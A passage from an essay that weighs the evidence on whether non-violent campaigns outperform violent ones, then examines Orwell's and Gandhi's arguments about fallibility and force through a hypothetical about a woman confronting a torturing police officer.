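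Chenoweth's team counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated goals within a year of its peak and had a decisive effect on the outcome (summarised in Asian American Books, 2026). This doesn't measure whether the campaign deserved to win, or whether people were better off ten years later. The study covers mass campaigns with large aims, such as overthrowing a government or expelling an occupier, so it doesn't show whether killing one torturer would protect his prisoners.

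Classifying and selecting campaigns also creates problems. Many campaigns that were mostly peaceful included some rioting or had armed allies, so a single label can leave out part of what happened. The data set covers "all known major" campaigns, and a peaceful movement that the police crush in its first week may never become major. Suppose researchers record 100 peaceful campaigns, of which 53 succeed, but miss another 50 that failed early. The true success rate would be 53 out of 150, or about 35%. People may also take up arms mainly against the most ruthless governments, which would make violence look less effective than it is.

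In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalysed and extended the evidence and found the estimates unstable. They concluded that the data give no clear basis for saying that peaceful campaigns are substantially more effective than violent ones, though they did not find that non-violence backfires.

This weakens the claim that peaceful methods work better, but it matters less to the argument from fallibility. If the two methods succeed about equally often, a person who may be wrong should still prefer the one whose mistakes are easier to correct. Violence would have to work considerably better to justify choosing it, and neither study suggests that it does on average. Violence may be the better method in a particular case, as it might have been against Hitler.

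Non-violent and violent movements have both become less successful. According to Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy*, Chenoweth found that fewer than 34% of non-violent revolutions and only 8% of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. The success rate of non-violent movements fell sharply but was still about four times that of violent ones. *Nonviolent Action Lab*, from Harvard's Ash Center, reports that about nine in ten mass movements for democracy since 2010 have ended in defeat. The figures differ partly because Chenoweth also counts campaigns with other goals.

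Peaceful campaigns have become much more common. Chenoweth's updated count in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* includes 325 non-violent campaigns and 303 armed ones. But the newer peaceful campaigns have drawn fewer participants, Peace Magazine reports, and size is a large part of what makes them succeed. Waging Nonviolence (2017) lists other explanations Chenoweth has suggested for why newer campaigns succeed less often: governments have become better at infiltrating movements and keeping powerful supporters loyal, and more of the mostly peaceful movements have members who fight in the streets or destroy property.

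Peaceful resisters also risk being killed. Peace Science Digest reports that mass killings occurred in 23% of non-violent campaigns and 68% of violent ones between 1955 and 2013. The difference may be partly because armed groups tend to face more brutal governments. Less extensive killing is common in both kinds of campaign, and 92% of the non-violent campaigns since 2007 met with some lethal violence, up from 80% between 1900 and 2006. People who choose peaceful methods so that they suffer for their own mistakes may therefore be killed, which is also irreversible.

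### Opponents who can hide what they do

In *Reflections on Gandhi* (1949), George Orwell objected that Gandhi's method depends on publicity. He couldn't see how it would work in a country where opponents of the government disappear at night. Without a free press and the right to hold meetings, people can't appeal to opinion abroad or build a mass movement, and they may not even be able to tell the government what they want. The British often imprisoned Gandhi, but the world knew. If Marta sits down outside the police station with a placard, the officer may torture her too, and nobody may hear of it.

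Gandhi had considered a milder version of this problem. In 1921 he wrote that the British might ban his movement from using the press, the post and the railways. He thought it could carry on by word of mouth and with newspapers that volunteers copied by hand, as they had in April 1919. But he assumed the movement had already spread throughout India, whereas Orwell was asking how anyone could start one. Gandhi also admitted that a struggle like the one in South Africa couldn't be carried on entirely without a newspaper.

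Still, people have sometimes resisted very harsh governments without violence. In 1942, most teachers in occupied Norway refused to join a new organisation meant to bring Nazi ideas into the schools. The government arrested about a thousand of them and sent hundreds to forced labour in the Arctic, but eventually gave up the plan. The teachers had power because the government needed somebody to teach. The prisoners in the officer's cells have no such work to withhold, so other people would have to refuse to work on their behalf, such as the clerks, drivers and cooks who keep the police station running.

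Orwell's objection therefore limits where the method works but doesn't refute it. He also thought that people who won't take life must often accept that lives will be lost in some other way. He credited Gandhi with facing this, since Gandhi admitted in 1942 that non-violent resistance to a Japanese invasion might lead to several million deaths.

### Would Gandhi have to let a murderer go free?

If people may use force only when they know the absolute truth, they may never use it. Nobody would be allowed to hold down a murderer or lock him up afterwards. Gandhi's premise then has the same defect as Kant's rule against risking wrongdoing, because leaving the murderer alone may also be wrong.

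In 1921, some students asked Gandhi what a man should do if someone is about to rape his sister. Gandhi answered that the brother should stand between them and be ready to die. He hoped the attacker would be ashamed and run away, or that the brother's courage would help his sister resist, but he admitted he might not have convinced the students. His answer undermines his own case for non-violence, because if the brother dies and the attack goes on, his sister suffers for a principle she may not share.

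Elsewhere Gandhi allowed exceptions. *Ahimsa or the way of Non-violence* includes his example of a man who runs through a town with a sword, killing everyone he meets, and whom nobody dares to capture alive. Gandhi thought anyone who killed this man would deserve the community's gratitude. According to Varkey, Gandhi also said he would advise violence if the only alternative were cowardice.

These remarks fit together better if Gandhi's premise is only about punishment. Punishing someone requires judging what he deserves, which is a difficult moral question. Someone who stops the man with the sword mainly has to see what he is doing, and other people can see it too. She could still be mistaken, since he might be rehearsing a play, but she doesn't need to know the absolute truth to grab his arm, and she can let go if she is wrong.

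On this reading, how much people need to know depends on what they intend to do and whether they can undo it. This view is more sensible than a complete ban, but it means that human ignorance alone can't rule out all violence. Gandhi had other reasons for opposing violence, including his belief that the good it does is temporary and the evil permanent.

The officer differs from both a man with a sword in the street and a prisoner awaiting punishment. Gandhi's argument applies in full if Marta wants to kill him for what he has done, because she would be judging what he deserves. It applies less clearly if she wants to stop what he will do tomorrow, though she would then be relying on a prediction rather than something everyone can see. Gandhi wrote that people who don't mind killing "a few officials" for the supposed good of their country act from hatred, cowardice and fear. That may be unfair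 to Marta, who is trying to save people from torture, but she can't rule out hatred as one of her motives.
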